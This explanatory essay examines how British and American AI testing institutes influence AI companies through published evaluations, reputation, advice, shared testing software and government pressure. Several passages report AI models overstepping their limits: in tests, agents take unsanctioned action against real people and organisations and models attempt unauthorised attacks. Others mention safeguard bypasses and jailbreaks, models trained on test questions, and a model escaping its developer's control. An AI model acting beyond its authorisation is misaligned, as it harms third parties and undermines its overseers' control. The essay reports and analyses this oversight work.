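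The institute published its findings within a week of the announcement. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. In a harder test, "The Last Ones", the model had to carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

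Because the simulated network had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, the institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended systems once someone had given it access to the network. The model failed to complete a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. CEPA later wrote that the institute had warned that Mythos could hack into "previously secure critical infrastructure", a much stronger claim than the institute had made.

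Anthropic had restricted the model before the institute published anything, so the evaluation can't have caused that decision. It probably had more influence on other governments. Liz Kendall reported soon afterwards that they were interested in the institute's work. The evaluation also helped Anthropic by independently confirming that the model was unusually capable. Within weeks, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished one of its simulations, which made Anthropic's model look less exceptional.

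Publication also has limits. The institute often keeps its results secret for security or commercial reasons, and TIME noted that it may not reveal whether a company acted on them. Published results can also come too late to affect the decision to launch a model. The institute reported on 28 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, but OpenAI had begun releasing the model 25 days earlier. The institute may have warned OpenAI privately before publishing its report.

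### How a testing body wins deference

In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), a history of American federal agencies between 1862 and 1928, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter studied how agencies gain power through reputation. He considered an agency autonomous if it could act on its own preferences and politicians deferred to it even when they would have preferred something else. He argued that autonomy required leaders who wanted something different from what politicians wanted, an agency able to carry it out, and a good reputation among many different groups, so that no single party or politician controlled the agency's support.

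One of Carpenter's cases resembles AI testing. Harvey Wiley, the chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture, had no power to ban food additives. In 1902 he began feeding preservatives to young volunteers, whom newspapers called the "Poison Squad", and he published the effects on their health. He also built alliances with women's clubs and state food officials. In 1906 Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act and gave his bureau a central role in enforcing it. Wiley's tests were only part of the reason the act passed, since Upton Sinclair's novel about the meatpacking industry, *The Jungle*, had also caused a public outcry. President Theodore Roosevelt later appointed a board of scientists that overruled some of Wiley's findings, and Wiley resigned in 1912.

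The British institute meets two of Carpenter's conditions fairly well. It can test models competently, and companies, security officials and some of its critics all value its work. Whether it can get its way when ministers disagree is less clear, because there is no well-documented public case of it trying. The American centre is in a weaker position because it has had fewer chances to maintain its reputation with the public since the White House stopped its reports.

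A testing body can also damage its own reputation. In 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that, during one of its routine hacking tests, AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". According to its *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute later tightened the security of its tests and investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorised attack during the test. Companies that had suffered similar failures could now point out that the government's experts had lost control of a test too. The institute may have limited the damage by disclosing the incident itself.

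### Private advice

An adviser usually has influence because someone more powerful is willing to listen. Thomas Kalil advised the Clinton and Obama White Houses on science and technology for 16 years. *Policy Entrepreneurship at the White House* (Kalil, 2017) describes how he got things done in a large organisation. He and his colleagues worked with Congress to let every federal agency offer prizes of up to $50 million for solving a problem. They also brought together agencies, companies, universities and charities to train 100,000 science and mathematics teachers.

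Kalil later described, in *The Magic Laptop Thought Experiment*, an exercise he uses to turn a vague goal into requests. The reader imagines a laptop that makes any press release written on it come true. The press release must state who has agreed to do what, in the form "organization A takes action B to achieve goal C". An adviser who wants "safe AI" doesn't yet have anything to ask for. If the adviser writes that a company will let the institute test its next model for four weeks before release, the adviser can see whom to call and what they might object to.

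Sunak's 2023 announcement would have failed this exercise because it didn't define what the companies had agreed to do. But the exercise doesn't give advisers influence they lack. Kalil worked in the White House, so people had good reason to return his calls, and his examples are mostly initiatives that went ahead.

A testing institute can similarly influence decisions by giving its findings to people with more power. A minister can use them to ask for money or start a review, and a security agency can use them to warn the organisations it protects. In April 2026 the British institute published work with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, on how defenders can use advanced AI. Its report on Mythos Preview also directed organisations to the centre's basic security scheme, advice that businesses may follow even if they would never read an AI evaluation.

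The letter from the institute's directors to Andy Burnham in November 2026 is a rare public example of advice to a prime minister, but its influence is hard to judge because it followed the cyber-attack. Outsiders seldom learn what an institute recommends in private, so they can't count how often ministers ignore the advice.

### How Inspect spread

The British institute also influences other testers through software. In spring 2024 it released Inspect, a free program that gives tasks to AI models, lets them use tools and marks their answers. By November, other governments and some leading developers were using it, according to Ilott and Leung in *Our First Year*. The institute also released dozens of ready-made tests for Inspect that month.

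People who use these tests often adopt the institute's methods too. A ready-made test comes with decisions about what to measure and what counts as success, and a busy team may accept them without much thought. These decisions can change the results considerably. For example, the institute has found that an AI agent can complete harder tasks when testers let it use more computing power, and that the limit they set changes how fast AI progress appears to be. Results are easier to compare if many organisations use similar settings.

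But a company can use Inspect and still ignore the results. Public tests are also easier to cheat on, because a developer can train a model on the questions, deliberately or by accident. The institute keeps the details of its most sensitive tests secret, so outsiders can't check them. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, told CEPA that he doubted any single evaluator could set global standards.

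### What companies fear if they refuse

A company may also cooperate because it expects the government to legislate if it refuses. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung presented the plan to put the institute on a statutory footing as a way to give developers clarity and the institute more power and independence. There was still no such law two years later, so companies probably take the threat of legislation less seriously now.

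The American government applied more immediate pressure in June 2026, after Amazon found what officials considered a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra restrictions for public use. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including some of Anthropic's own employees, from using either model (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

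Less than two weeks later, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the government had never made such a request of an American company before a launch. OpenAI agreed and began with around 20 approved companies (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)), but said this shouldn't become the long-term norm.

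In July the administration cleared a wider release after technical testing and talks with OpenAI, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026), which cited an earlier Axios story. A White House official disputed that description, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

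The official was right that Trump's June order ruled out compulsory licences, but Gold reported that on 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written of working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. When the White House made its request, OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department force a competitor's models off the market. OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had good reason to think refusing would be risky. The two White House offices had influence because another part of the government had recently used its formal powers.

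### Has an institute's finding delayed a release?

There is no documented case of a finding by the British or American institute delaying or stopping a model's release. The table shows the most relevant cases.

| Model | What happened to the release | What prompted this | The institutes' known role | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | Went ahead | Anthropic's decision | Found that users could get around its safeguards | TIME |
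| GPT-5, 2025 | Went ahead after repairs | Vulnerabilities found in testing | Britain found more than a dozen of them | CEPA |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Limited to selected organisations | Anthropic's own assessment | Britain tested the model and published results | AI Security Institute |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Suspended for 19 days after release | Amazon's finding and the government's export ban | The US centre tested the new safeguards | Gold; CyberScoop |
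| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Limited at first, then wider | A White House request | No public finding that led to the request | Axios |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Shelved | OpenAI's internal tests | None reported | Reuters |

GPT-5 comes closest, because OpenAI changed its safeguards before launch in response to the institute's findings. Nobody has reported that this delayed the launch.

The lack of a documented delay is weak evidence that the institutes have never caused one, because companies rarely explain their release dates and the institutes keep many findings private. A company might also postpone a launch for several reasons and mention only the most flattering. Even so, a government that wanted to show the value of voluntary testing would have good reason to publicise a clear success.

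### A free service to the companies?

Critics of voluntary testing think it helps the companies too much. TIME wrote that, from one angle, the British institute could look like "a taxpayer-funded helper" to companies worth billions of dollars. The public pays skilled people to find faults in a private product, and the company then decides which faults to fix and when to sell the product. The institute also has to stay on good terms with the companies, which could make it less willing to criticise them.

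The Ada Lovelace Institute made the most detailed version of this criticism in May 2024, after interviewing dozens of people who worked on evaluations. It warned that companies could choose favourable tests or train their models to pass them. A company might also give testers one version of a model and sell another, whose behaviour could differ in unexpected ways.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's more basic objection was that safety depends on how people use a product. A test of GPT-4 reveals little about a medical app built on it, because the app may have different instructions and users, and its mistakes may have different consequences. ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* reported that the institute's later study similarly found evaluations useful but unable to establish safety on their own.

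The British institute's leaders accept some of this. Irving told TIME that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies and that this was "hard to avoid" in a purely voluntary system. He also said that the science of evaluation was too weak to rule out every risk, and that some experiments needed for more confidence could only take place at the companies. Ilott and Leung wrote that the institute's tests were not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorsed a model as safe.

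Leung replied to TIME that the public needs a body to represent it in important decisions about AI, and that only governments can do this legitimately. To do it well, a government needs people who understand the technology. This is a good argument for funding a testing institute, but it also supports the critics' case for giving the institute more power. If only a government can legitimately make these decisions, it is odd to leave the final decision on every release to a company.

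Ian Hogarth replied that AI safety benefits people everywhere and that no company or country could achieve it alone. His point helps answer the complaint about cost, because a jailbreak the institute finds in GPT-5 could otherwise harm people who never used the model. But it doesn't explain why taxpayers should pay for all of this work when the companies also benefit.

The GPT-5 repairs suggest that the arrangement can benefit the public even when it also benefits the company. It works best when their interests align, as they usually do when a flaw is embarrassing and easy to fix. A harder test would be a finding that the company could fix only by cancelling a profitable release, but there is no public example of one.

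### What legal powers would add

The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted Parliament to give the British institute and other regulators the power to demand access to models, training data and documents, block the release of unsafe models, and take unsafe products off the market. It argued that testing was "only meaningful" with such powers, and compared the existing system to testing drugs by standards that only the drug company had set.

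If the institute had a right to access models, it would have less need to stay friendly with companies. A company couldn't respond to a critical report by withholding its next model, so the institute could publish with less fear. Access to training data could also help testers check whether a model had been trained on their questions. The power to block a release would matter most when a company disagreed with the institute or didn't want to pay for a fix.

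These powers would be expensive. The Ada Lovelace Institute noted that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, compared with £66 million for the AI Security Institute, and that an AI regulator could cost even more because of the specialists and computing power it would need. It suggested that industry fees might cover the cost, as they do in medicine and finance. A regulator that relies on such fees has to guard against another form of capture.

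The state of the science is a bigger difficulty. A drug regulator can use trials that measure a drug's effects on patients, but Irving says nobody can yet rule out all the risks of a frontier model. An institute with the power to approve models might have to turn uncertain results into a yes or no. It could be too cautious, or it could approve a model and then be reluctant to admit a mistake. The Ada Lovelace Institute's answer was to test products where people use them, together with the regulators for each industry. That would help with a medical app, but less with a model that might escape its developer's control before anyone sells it.

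Companies might also share less if the institute could punish them. Under the voluntary system, developers have often provided models with their safeguards removed, but they might hesitate if the test results could be used to ban their products. Britain also has limited power over American companies, which could release their models elsewhere first. But a market of nearly 70 million people gives them some reason to comply, and Britain could ask other countries to adopt similar rules.

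The suspension of Fable 5 illustrates how a government can use formal power without a settled procedure. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. The company then built a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic says researchers at the American centre tested the safeguards from before and after the change and found both extraordinarily strong (ICTbusiness' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*).

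The filter also blocked more harmless requests, and CyberScoop reported that it would probably make Fable 5 harder to use for defending computer systems. Anthropic promised to give the government access to models before release, share information about misuse and contribute to joint research, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*. Anthropic had already agreed to some of this voluntarily in 2024. The ban got a quick response, but if the old safeguards really were strong, it may have done little to make the model safer.

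Parliament could separate testing from enforcement. A paper from the research organisation GovAI proposes a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development that would set broad principles instead of detailed rules (*From Turing to Tomorrow*). If this were a separate body, the AI Security Institute could keep working closely with companies while the regulator dealt with those that refused to act. Parliament would still have to decide whether the institute must share its findings with the regulator. A duty to share may make companies less open with the institute's testers, but without one the regulator could miss the most important evidence.
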